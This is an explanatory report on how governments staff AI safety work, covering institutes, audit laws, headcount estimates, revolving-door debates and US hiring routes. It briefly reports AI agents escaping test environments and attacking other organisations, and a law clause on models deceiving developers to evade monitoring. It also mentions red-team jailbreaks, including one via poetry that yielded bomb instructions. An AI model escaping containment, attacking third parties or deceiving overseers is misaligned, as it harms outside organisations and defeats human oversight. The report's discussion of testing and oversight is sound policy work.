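# Building a national AI safety workforce: training, government placements and the shortage of people with frontier experience

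## The work, the people who do it, and where frontier experience is found

A national AI safety workforce is the people a government relies on to understand the most capable AI models and limit the harm they could do. Some work in ministries, regulators and legislatures. Others work for an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was first the US AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Governments also consult or hire specialists from universities, audit firms and non-profit organisations.

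Most of this work concerns a few companies, called frontier developers, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Capability is hard to define in law, so legislators measure computing power instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including later rounds of training. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

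Most of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that train them, and governments have to check those companies.

### Four kinds of work

Testing comes first because the other work depends on its results. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. To measure how much a model could help with a cyber attack, a tester builds a set of realistic tasks, gives the model the tools an attacker would have, runs it many times and scores the attempts. The AI Security Institute studies cyber misuse this way, and also studies how well developers' safeguards hold, whether models behave as intended, and whether a model could copy itself or manipulate people.

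Much of the skill in testing a model lies in elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and settings to bring out the model's full ability. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the tester wrote a poor prompt and gave it no way to run code, and testers cannot tell which from the score alone. They therefore need skills in machine learning, software engineering and statistics, and the team needs an expert in the danger being tested, such as a virologist or a specialist in network intrusion. Security specialists are in particular demand. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a survey of published material on hiring in the field, cites an analysis of the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Nearly half of the AI companies' vacancies there called for information security skills. Regulators need the same specialists, and very few programmes train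 them.

A second job is to review developers' claims about their own safety. The large developers publish frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for, at what level they would add protections, and how they decide whether to release a model. A reviewer has to judge whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was any good. Checking compliance takes an auditor's habits, such as comparing documents with practice, tracing who signed what, and finding out whether the senior staff responsible for safety have any power. To assess the framework itself, a reviewer needs enough technical knowledge to tell whether a test could have detected the danger. A company can truthfully report that its model did not show a dangerous capability in a test, but the report will still mislead if the testers did too little to draw that capability out.

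Writing standards and rules requires both legal drafting skill and fairly exact knowledge of how developers work. For example, one clause of the Illinois definition of a "critical safety incident" covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, but excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. A drafter who did not know that testers provoke deception on purpose could easily have made ordinary safety research reportable as incidents. Another clause covers loss of control only where it causes death or bodily injury. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself through software tools) could escape its test environment and hack a company, and that clause would not cover the event if nobody was hurt.

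Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes several incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organisations. California's incident-reporting duty has a high threshold, and in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend it to a range of loss-of-control incidents.

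Finally, ministers and legislators need advisers who can explain what a test result means for a decision they have to take soon. Such advice sometimes leads directly to a law. According to California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Newsom convened a group of AI researchers in 2024, the group reported in June 2025, and the state then based its frontier-model law, Senate Bill 53, on the group's recommendations. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says advisers need knowledge of how agencies and procedures work, the ability to write clear memos for non-experts, good relations across party lines, a sense of political timing and a tolerance for partial wins. These skills have little to do with running models and are hard to learn by reading, so employers often expect an internship in a government institution. The survey also points to strong demand for people who combine technical understanding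 with policy knowledge, though it bases that finding on unpublished data and describes public information on governance hiring as almost nonexistent.

So a government is looking for several sorts of people, and only some of the posts call for anyone who has trained a model.

### Three degrees of frontier experience

Frontier experience, strictly defined, is first-hand work on training, testing or safeguarding a leading model inside a frontier developer. People often use the phrase more loosely, which can change whether a government counts as having such experience.

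Researchers and engineers who trained or safeguarded a leading model have frontier experience in the full sense. They have worked with unreleased versions of the model, chosen the tests and seen how the results informed its release.

Other employees of the same companies worked in policy, law, communications or operations. They know how their company makes decisions and who can stop a launch, which is useful to a regulator, but they may never have run an evaluation.

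Outside testers with privileged access form another group. Some work for AI safety institutes and others for third-party evaluators, which test models but belong to neither the developer nor the government. METR, an American non-profit, is the best known. The AI Security Institute receives models before release and describes its access to the companies' development approaches as "privileged". Its staff can compare models from several developers, which an employee of one company rarely can. But they see only what developers agree to show them, and they do not take part in training.

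AISI's leaders have different degrees of frontier experience. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advises the Prime Minister on AI, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Counting AISI's former OpenAI staff would lump together governance and technical careers and miss people who learned the work by testing models at AISI itself.

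### How many people there are

Nobody appears to have published a count of people with frontier experience. Two estimates come near it, and each measures something else.

The most detailed public count of the AI safety field, from September 2025, puts it at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, compared with about 400 in 2022. Some 600 are in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The compiler searched for organisations with ordinary search engines and an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. The total therefore covers organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety and misses many academics who do the same research under another name. It also has errors in both directions. One university centre reported nearly twice the technical staff that the count listed, while a researcher at a centre listed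 with 25 people thought that perhaps a quarter of them should have been counted. One research group is listed twice.

Three public bodies made up about an eighth of the field in the count: the AI Security Institute (AISI) with 75 people, the European AI Office with 50 and the American institute with 10. These figures are also rough, as AISI now reports more than 100 technical staff alone.

The survey of hiring material, compiled in late April 2026, found no reliable headcount for 2026 and listed one among the things somebody should publish. The total has probably risen, since more than 2,000 people are due to finish research fellowships in 2026, though not all of them will stay in the field. These fellowships are paid, fixed-term programmes in which a newcomer does AI safety research under an experienced mentor.

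The other estimate is of safety staff inside the companies. In a March 2026 Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) reported that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, at most 3.4 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. The companies had declined to give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to produce some. According to the version in Mint, the firm searched for staff doing safety-related work by crawling LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It counted broadly, including people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts and even participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for finding flaws).

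Three of the companies objected that the estimate was too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic argued that safety is part of the work of all its key teams, and that the figure of 119 for its own safety staff "materially understates" how many people there work on reducing risks from advanced AI. xAI did not reply. The objection is partly fair, because it is hard to tell from a LinkedIn profile what an engineer works on, and Olson concedes that the method probably missed people. But the count also used broad criteria, which would push the estimate up, and the companies could easily resolve the question from their own staff records.

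The two estimates depend heavily on how each defines safety staff. The 2025 count found 105 safety staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including 40 at Anthropic. Six months later, Glass.ai counted 119 at Anthropic alone. Hiring is unlikely to explain most of that gap. The earlier count looked for teams working full time on technical safety or governance, whereas Glass.ai also included people who secure the systems and people who try to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health.

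The pool of potential government recruits with frontier experience in the strict sense is larger than a safety headcount suggests, because many people who trained leading models never belonged to a safety team. It is also much smaller than 11,000, since companies of that size employ salespeople and lawyers too. It includes former employees, whom neither estimate was designed to count.

People with frontier experience are also concentrated geographically. According to California's executive order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, which gives Britain a local source of these people that most countries lack.

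### New laws and the posts they create

Until recently, governments could choose how much AI safety expertise to have. Laws that passed or took effect in 2026 make some of this work mandatory and set deadlines for it.

Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditing jobs will be in private firms, and the law requires these firms to have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

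The act also creates work for the state government. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security within 72 hours, and send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The agency will need staff who can understand these reports and, from 2029, write a yearly report of its own.

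California will require AI auditors to register, although the audits themselves are voluntary. A law enacted on 9 September requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom has since brought the timetable forward, with key work on the register due by 1 December 2027 (Asianet Newsable, *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, gave CBS News her reason for it: "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework" (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

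The register creates jobs for auditors in firms and for officials who register them and investigate complaints. It is less clear how many auditors will find customers. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) reports that no company needs an audit to do business in the state, although under a companion law, SB 813, a court may treat one as relevant if somebody sues over harm from a model. SB 813 also creates a higher, voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations", which must demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. Auditors join the basic register by supplying business details, any certifications, a description of services and a written operating procedure, so registration alone will be little evidence of technical skill.

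Demand could soon grow again. Newsom's order calls for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether verification organisations should work on site at frontier developers. If the legislature agrees that they should, California will need people who can work inside a developer's laboratory every day while remaining accountable to someone other than the developer.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models, the broad legal category that includes frontier models. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine providers. The Commission's AI Office therefore needs evaluators, lawyers and investigators, as well as outside experts it can call on.

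Illinois law requires auditors to have expertise in frontier models. California bars an audit firm from assigning anyone who, within the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. An Illinois auditor would therefore want to hire a safety engineer who has just left a developer, but a California auditor could not assign her to audit her old team's work for a year. The leading companies have perhaps a few hundred safety staff, so a rule like California's excludes some of the few people with the right experience, which may well be justified by the independence it protects.

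### Why part of the workforce has to be domestic

A government could try to buy this expertise abroad or rely on an ally's results. Some of the obstacles are hiring rules. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, some posts in public institutions require citizenship or a security clearance (official vetting before a person may see secrets), others require a degree in law or policy, and governance work usually means living near the institution, for instance in Washington or Brussels. The survey doesn't report how many posts have these requirements, so we can't tell from it how much they shrink the pool of candidates.

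Testers need clearance largely because the work involves classified information. To judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear or biological weapon, a tester has to compare its answers with knowledge that states keep secret. Intelligence agencies also will not share what they know about hostile groups with a foreign contractor. The AI Security Institute has a way to get such information because it is part of a government department and has hired from the national security community. A university team or a foreign evaluator would have more trouble getting it.

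The less obvious problem is dependence on another state. AISI informs its own and allied governments about new capabilities and risks. An ally with no testers can read the findings, but it cannot repeat the tests, question how the testers elicited the model's capabilities, or decide which risk they examine next. It also has no fallback if the other government stops sharing or a developer withdraws access.

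A government needs its own expertise even to decide whether to trust someone else's work. The Illinois General Assembly allows developers to meet the state's duties by following a federal rule instead, if that rule is at least substantially equivalent, and someone in the state government will have to decide whether it is.

Not every specialist needs to be a citizen. Research on published models requires no security clearance, and AISI's testing software, Inspect, is free for anyone to use. A small country could reasonably leave most testing to others and keep a few people with clearance who can scrutinise the results. The minimum number is a matter of judgement, and there is little published evidence on it.

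### Where the views divide

Much of the disagreement stems from tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing and find hard to write down. If good testing and good judgement about safety claims depend on it, and only developers' employees can acquire it, governments have little choice but to recruit from those companies. But if people can learn most of it from published research or by testing models from outside, governments can train their own staff.

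Critics of recruiting from AI companies worry about the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it oversees. This movement can lead to regulatory capture, where the regulator serves the industry instead of the public. Supporters reply that officials who cannot follow a developer's argument are also easy to capture.

People also disagree about how to retain expertise. Some want permanent specialists. Others prefer government placements or secondments. A placement is a fixed-term post in a ministry, agency or legislature for an outside specialist, often with a third party paying the salary. In a secondment, an employer lends someone who has a right to return. Some would add surge capacity, which means arranging in advance to bring outside experts into government quickly in a crisis. The choice depends partly on whether the work is steady or comes in bursts,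 and partly on what a government can pay.

It is hard to establish the counterfactual effect of fellowships and placements, which is the difference they make compared with what participants would have done without them. A fellow who now works at AISI might have got there anyway. A programme could also recruit well, train well and keep everyone without improving policy. Most of these schemes are based on the assumption that they do improve policy, but few people have tried to test it.

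## Whether governments should recruit from AI companies or keep their distance

Some people think governments should hire from frontier developers because nobody else knows enough about the models. Others think governments should keep their distance from those companies and hire independent people who know how the state works. Both sides have made their case mostly piecemeal, in interviews, progress reports and job adverts, and several people who support one side concede part of the other's argument.

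### The case for hiring from the companies

Supporters of recruiting from AI companies argue that developers do not publish what a tester most needs to know about a frontier model, and that this knowledge changes within months. They add that developers take outside testers seriously only if those testers clearly understand the work. If they are right, a government without people who have built or safeguarded such models would have to rely on the companies' claims about what the models can do.

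Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, made that last worry central to his plans when he became the first chair of the British team that grew into AISI. The team, then called the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), said in its first progress report that it wanted a neutral third party to develop evaluations, because otherwise "we risk AI companies marking their own homework". When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had about 1,500 civil servants, employed one frontier AI researcher. The report quotes Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as saying that nobody in government could get the technology right. Hogarth replied that this "cannot be true" if society is to cope with AI, and began hiring.

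Hogarth, the founder of AISI, argued forcefully for frontier expertise and measured his progress by his researchers' combined years of experience. After 11 weeks they had more than 50 years of frontier experience between them, and by the second report they had 150, according to *Frontier AI Taskforce*. But he was using "frontier" loosely, because some of his first team had never worked for a developer. Some early recruits had worked at DeepMind or Microsoft, while others came from non-profits such as Redwood Research, and the research director was an Oxford professor who kept his university post.

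There is decent evidence that important knowledge is unpublished. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers are not told how the leading models are trained. Governments can narrow that gap by hiring people who have trained such models, although these recruits would probably still owe their old employers confidentiality and could bring skill and judgement more easily than facts.

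Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, wrote *Reflections on AISI* as he prepared to leave the institute. In it, he says that some research still goes most smoothly inside a company, such as full-scale reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and work that needs complete access to the inner workings of the most capable models.

Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that what keeps her up at night is how fast the technology moves compared with the institutions that have to respond. In the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth similarly wrote that a government can keep pace only if it "can ship fast and iterate".

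However, the speed of AI development also complicates the case for recruiting from the companies. Leung left OpenAI in October 2023 and Irving left DeepMind that December. If the knowledge that matters goes out of date within months, whatever either of them knew about unreleased models had lost most of its value well before 2026. A government would then need a steady supply of new recruits, or enough access to unreleased models to keep its existing staff current, which would reduce its need for recruits.

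The claim about being taken seriously also has some support. Xander Davies leads AISI's red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses in their safeguards. His team got past the protections on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, and he says companies try to fix what the team finds and then report back. The New York Times also reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Developers evidently respect competent testers, but Davies came to AISI after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, so his example doesn't show that testers need to have gained their skill at a developer.

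In the United States, most AI experts work outside government. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study based on interviews with practitioners, describes federal teams as small, overextended and without the range of disciplines a major AI crisis would require, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers. It also finds expertise in universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres. A government that needs outside experts could therefore hire many of them without recruiting from AI companies.

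Leung and Irving gave reasons for moving into government other than bringing company knowledge with them. Leung, who took a large pay cut, told Perrigo in *Jade Leung* that decisions about AI systems should belong to a public body that represents people, outside the organisations that develop the models. Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that most people at the companies mean well, but market forces constantly push them to choose speed over caution. He also thought senior researchers were scarcer in work close to policy than in company safety teams. TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* quotes him as saying that even companies that want to put safety first "are not in a position where that's easy to do".

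Recruits like these are hard to portray as agents of their former employers, since they left partly because they doubted that companies could restrain themselves. They also volunteered, and gave up a great deal of money to do so. A government that recruited in larger numbers, or borrowed staff from the companies, might well get people with more ordinary motives.

### The case for keeping a distance

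Critics of recruiting from AI companies think that former employees bring their company's assumptions into government, stay friends with people there, and sometimes still own its shares. They expect officials who hope for a company job to avoid offending a future employer. They also think that policy usually fails because the people making it do not understand law and institutions, in which case hiring former engineers would not prevent most failures.

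Irving describes an assumption he brought with him from DeepMind. When he left, he believed he was setting technical safety research aside, because most of the work he would have wanted to do seemed to fit better inside a developer. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls this "a bad take" and blames it, "uncharitably", on his "AI lab blinders". He says company safety teams work within a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because their access makes some work easier, and partly because of cultural preference and groupthink. He writes that it is easy to conclude that the research a company does best is also the most important.

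Irving was an experienced researcher who already worried about market pressure, but he still brought that assumption with him and changed his mind during about two years in government. If his case is typical, former company staff do bring the companies' way of thinking with them, and they can lose it over time. But Irving is only one person, and he is unusually candid. A new recruit with the same assumption might spend those two years choosing which risks a government tests for.

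Campaigners worry more about the jobs that officials take after leaving government. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026) calls the revolving door a tool that the industry uses to get what it wants, from lax regulation to lucrative contracts. Dardari writes for the Revolving Door Project, an American campaign group that also keeps a running list of such moves, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026). The argument needs evidence that officials treated a company leniently while in office, but a list of this kind can only show that they later took the jobs.

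Tom Brake, who runs the British campaign group Unlock Democracy, makes a different objection, which applies even if no official has treated a company leniently. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, he argues that an official who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving government can weaken the state's position when it later wants to argue for caution.

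Supporters of recruitment would probably accept much of the argument that knowledge of government matters. Hogarth called building his team of civil servants "as important as the technical team", and chose Ollie Ilott, who had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office, as its director. The institute still recruits people with government experience. The AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead* advert is for a "seasoned Whitehall operator", and the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* advert describes around 250 staff, including both experienced civil servants and researchers who would typically work at frontier companies.

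The stronger claim, that *most* policy failures come from ignorance of law and institutions, is much harder to support. Nobody seems to have counted such failures in AI policy, which is young and has few finished cases. Skilled lawyers would also make some mistakes through technical ignorance, such as leaving out the exception in Illinois law for deception that testers provoke on purpose.

Keeping away from companies does not guarantee independence either, because officials also answer to politicians. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, that officials at CAISSI were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the centre's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry, while others think that being closer to the President could bring it prominence and money. Straight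 Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration had already removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. A government can invoke distance from the companies for political reasons, but this does not protect its testers from political pressure.

### Experts who stay at universities

In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, published in the law and national security publication Lawfare in September 2026, Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas explain why they chose not to work at AI companies. They argue that AI expertise is gathering in what they call the "Silicon Tower", and say that friends and colleagues have left posts at leading universities, including their own, to work there. As professors and students leave, society risks losing the expertise it needs to govern what the companies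 build.

Their account of what the companies know could also be used to argue for recruitment. They write that researchers at OpenAI have models months ahead of anything the public can use. For the median researcher there, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. That figure comes from OpenAI, which has reasons to publish a flattering one. But if it is even roughly right, people inside the company have better tools as well as better information, and outside scholars could fall further behind each year.

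The article accepts that the companies are ahead but still treats the movement of experts into them as a loss. These positions are consistent because a government needs someone who can tell it whether a former employee's view is common in the field or particular to her old company. Universities are an obvious place to find such a person, and they also teach the next group of specialists. When a professor joins a developer, public life loses an expert and students lose a teacher. If a government later hires that professor, the expert returns to public life but the students still don't have their teacher.

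Universities were losing ground in safety research anyway. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes the work shifting from academia to AI companies, and to non-profits that have more resources and can move faster. It is unclear whether money would reverse the trend. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* advises universities not to compete with technology companies on pay, partly because wage inequality within academia has been growing for decades, and to stay committed to the public interest instead. That may be sensible, but it means relying on people who, like Chandar and Frazier, choose to stay.

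Irving's own career offers some support for independent research outside universities. He did not return to a developer. Reed (2026), introducing his 80,000 Hours podcast interview, describes him as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new non-profit pursuing neglected approaches to safety.

### Selling shares, stepping aside and waiting

Supporters of recruitment say governments already have rules for conflicts of interest. A recruit can sell her shares in the companies she will oversee (divestment) and stay out of decisions that affect a company she has ties to (recusal). For a set time after she leaves government, a cooling-off rule can limit what she does for a new employer.

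Hogarth's appointment shows how demanding divestment can be. He held shares in four companies directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. According to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he sold his holdings in the first three, and in a fifth company, Faculty, that was out of scope. He also arranged to receive no personal gain from Stability AI. The sale price was the shares' value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from any later rise. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, might soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth told The New York Times that it "wasn't a trivial decision", as he has a mortgage.

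These terms remove the obvious incentive but leave two weaknesses. Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm, and outsiders cannot easily check whether he kept his agreement to stay out of its decisions on companies within the institute's scope. The government was also slow to be open about the deal. In an early letter to a parliamentary committee, DSIT called the signed agreement commercially sensitive and offered only a summary.

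The United States has moved towards looser terms for its Tech Force, a programme that brings technologists into federal agencies for fixed terms. The programme mainly modernises government technology and does not test frontier models, but its rules show how far a government may go to attract people from industry. More than 20 companies, including OpenAI and xAI, are to supply managers who take leave from their jobs and may return. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026), participants do not have to sell their shares.

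A criminal statute generally bars federal employees from taking outside pay for their government service. This was an obstacle to recruiting technology workers, who often receive shares that vest, or become theirs, only after several years. Some of these shares would vest while they were in government. Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. In *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (Kupor, 2026), he argues that shares earned in earlier years and vesting on their original schedule are not payment for the government job, and that giving them up would be "unworkable" for nearly anyone he wants to recruit. The Justice Department agreed in March 2026 that such vesting is generally lawful, in an opinion that binds the executive branch.

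That settles the question of pay but not the harder problem of influence. A separate law bars officials from taking part in matters in which they have a financial interest, and the Justice Department was asked to assume that Tech Force staff would stay out of anything affecting their home company. In Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026), Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in the George W. Bush White House, said "that's where the danger is" and that advising on AI while holding AI shares would have been "a no-go" in his day. Fortune (2026) reported that Kupor promised safeguards. In August, CREW's *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor’s financial conflicts of interest* (2026) asked the agency's watchdog to look into Kupor's stake in a company he was promoting as a Tech Force partner. The request is a campaign group's complaint and does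 not establish wrongdoing.

Recusal would work especially badly in a team that tests frontier models. A former OpenAI engineer who stays out of OpenAI matters cannot test the models she knows best, although the government presumably hired her for that knowledge. If she still holds OpenAI shares, she also has an interest in the report on Anthropic, because there are so few leading developers that a damaging report on one could raise the value of its rivals. An evaluator therefore has to sell her shares, since recusal from all these cases would leave her with almost nothing to do.

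Even when no shares are involved, recusal may not satisfy the public. Matt Clifford helped create the taskforce that became AISI, and he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science with British public money. In September 2026 he took a job at Anthropic, dealing with governments outside North America, and planned to keep the ARIA chair. ARIA is a customer of Anthropic. A government department reviewed the overlap and approved it on the condition that Clifford recuse himself where a conflict could arise. He announced his resignation from ARIA five days after joining Anthropic. The Next Web notes that nobody has alleged he did anything improper.

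Three days earlier, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had written to the AI minister to ask whether the government would ever judge a conflict "too significant to be managed through recusal" (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford was going to hold both jobs at once, which is a worse conflict than an engineer has after leaving a developer for good. The American managers on leave are much closer to Clifford's position than to the engineer's.

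British cooling-off rules mostly restrict lobbying and the use of inside information. The Civil Service Commission's *Advice Letter Michael Potter Advisory Board Member UKAI* (2026) allows a former official to join the advisory board of an AI trade body, provided that he does not use privileged information or, for two years after leaving office, lobby the government on the body's behalf. In the United States, an official involved in awarding a contract worth more than $10 million may not take pay from the contractor for a year, according to FedScoop's *The revolving door for tech officials at Trump’s DHS*, but the law does not bar officials from working for any particular company.

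These rules do little to stop an official from softening a report because she would like a job with the developer later. A two-year ban on lobbying hardly restricts a researcher who wants to go back to research. A ban on working for any developer she had tested would address the problem directly, but it would also deter many of the people a government wants to hire.

Cooling-off periods also rely on knowledge going out of date. When former Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted to advise Anthropic, the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* noted that he had last had access to government information 14 months earlier, which made it less likely to be current. But it added that it is hard to demonstrate that everything he knew is obsolete. The same holds for people moving the other way, under rules like California's for auditors. If frontier knowledge goes out of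 date within months, an engineer who has waited long enough to be considered independent has lost some of the expertise that made her worth hiring.

### Whether senior testers want a company job

Joseph Bloom, who leads a research team at AISI, has addressed the worry about future jobs more directly than the rules do. In an online exchange about vacancies on his team, he argued that the more senior AISI staff are, the more likely it is that they could already work for a frontier developer but choose not to, and so have no strong reason to please the companies. He conceded that more junior staff might have that motive. He also thought that the pressures to overstate and understate risks roughly cancel out.

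Bloom was recruiting at the time and called the argument a quick, personal response, so it would be unfair to treat it as a fully developed case. It is still a good argument, though a limited one. The New York Times reports that many AISI staff gave up pay packages worth millions, and people who badly wanted to work for a developer would presumably have taken the money.

They may still want to later. People who describe government as a "tour of duty", as some AISI staff do, expect to do something else afterwards. People who turn down a company salary can also keep their friendships and habits of thought. Irving had left the companies and still had his blinders on. Bloom's concession about junior staff could matter a great deal if they do much of the testing and no senior colleague checks their conclusions.

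### What each view predicts

If the supporters of recruitment are right, testing teams that include former developer staff should find dangerous abilities that equally well-funded teams miss. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, but this isn't enough evidence, because outsiders regularly find gaps too. Academics in Italy, for example, recently used poetry to get bomb-making instructions out of a model. A better test would give a team with former insiders and a team without them the same model, access and time, and compare what they got out of it. The former insiders' advantage should also shrink the longer they have been away, unless the government has kept them supplied with new models. If the supporters are right, governments that lack such people would also more often accept a company's assurance that later proves false.

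If the case for distance is right, university-trained testers would do about as well as former company staff once they had the same access. Former employees would be gentler on their old company than on its rivals, and officials who later join a developer would have grown more lenient towards it before they left government. Government teams full of former company researchers would study much the same risks as the companies do, in much the same ways. When policy goes wrong, reviewers would blame a badly drafted power or a missing legal duty more often than a misread test.

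Some of these predictions will be hard to check. Institutes usually publish without naming individual authors, so a reader can't tell which tester wrote a lenient sentence, and AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. The number of people who leave a developer for government is also small, and comparing their work with that of people who stay can't correct for the other differences between the two groups. Both views could also be right about different jobs, since a government might need a former engineer to test a model and a career official to write the rule that follows.

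## Whether to build a permanent staff or call in outside experts

A government can hire experts permanently, or call them in when needed while they keep their present jobs. The most detailed arguments for both options come from the United States, where federal pay is far below industry pay and the government's own testing centre is small.

### The case for calling experts in

In November 2025 the Institute for Law & AI published *Building AI surge capacity*, which examines how the federal government could bring in outside specialists within days or weeks of an AI-related emergency. The institute doubts that the government could afford to keep enough of them on permanent staff, because paying hundreds of specialists competitive salaries would strain federal budgets, and legal limits on pay would probably prevent it. The best-paid researchers at frontier developers earn seven or eight figures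 a year, while federal salaries do not exceed six figures.

The institute also points out that expertise quickly becomes outdated. This is a stronger argument for calling in outside experts than for hiring them permanently, because an engineer who keeps her job at a developer stays up to date at the company's expense.

The institute also argues that nobody knows which skills the next emergency will require. It describes seven possible crises, from a model that works out secrets about spy satellites from public sources to a drug-discovery agent that tries to get a toxic chemical made. It sorts the technical skills needed into eight categories. If hackers stole a model with strong biological design abilities, the government would mainly need people from two categories, testers and specialists in defending models against attack. A hidden flaw in a model that protects the power grid would call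 for six. A permanent team large enough to cover every case would include many people with little to do unless a crisis required their skills, which might never happen.

The institute still considers permanent capacity important, and its study covers only how to respond to crises, not how to prevent them. The study is also limited to US citizens, because others cannot normally get a security clearance. This shrinks the reserve considerably, since non-citizens earned 59 percent of the AI doctorates awarded by American universities in 2022.

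### The legal routes

Three federal hiring authorities let an agency skip the usual competition for a post. One of them, Schedule A, is a collection of separate permissions. An agency can also buy expertise through a contract. The table is based on the account by the Institute for Law & AI.

| Route | Who may come | For how long | Pay | Conflict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, after 90 days with that employer | Two years, with one extension of up to two more | The agency and the employer negotiate, and either may pay the whole cost | Largely those for federal employees |
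| Expert or consultant | Anyone | No limit if she works only when called; normally two years if she works more than half-time | Up to a rate of about $163,000 a year (2025), or nothing if she waives it | Those for federal employees |
| Schedule A, critical hiring need | Anyone | 30 days, with one extension of 30 | Standard federal scale | Those for federal employees |
| Schedule A, university faculty | Members of an accredited university's faculty | 130 working days a year | Standard federal scale | Those for federal employees |
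| Schedule A, fellowships and exchanges | People on an approved programme, including from industry | Up to four years | Standard federal scale | Those for federal employees |
| Contract | Staff of the organisation that holds the contract | As the contract provides | The contractor pays its staff | Few personal rules, but limits on the contractor's own conflicts |

Borrowing experts under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act can cost the government very little, since a university or a foundation may keep paying their salaries. The Act covers organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, but excludes for-profit companies and therefore most people with frontier experience. The lending organisation can also end the loan at any time, and it may well want its best people back during a crisis.

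A consultant can come from a developer and keep her company salary if she waives federal pay. But she may not do the work of the agency's regular employees or fill in during a staff shortage. An agency that already has a good testing team could therefore have trouble using consultants to enlarge it. Schedule A hiring for critical needs has no such restriction and is probably the fastest of the three routes, though no one can serve under it for more than 60 days in a year. The Office of Personnel Management can create further Schedule A categories without asking Congress.

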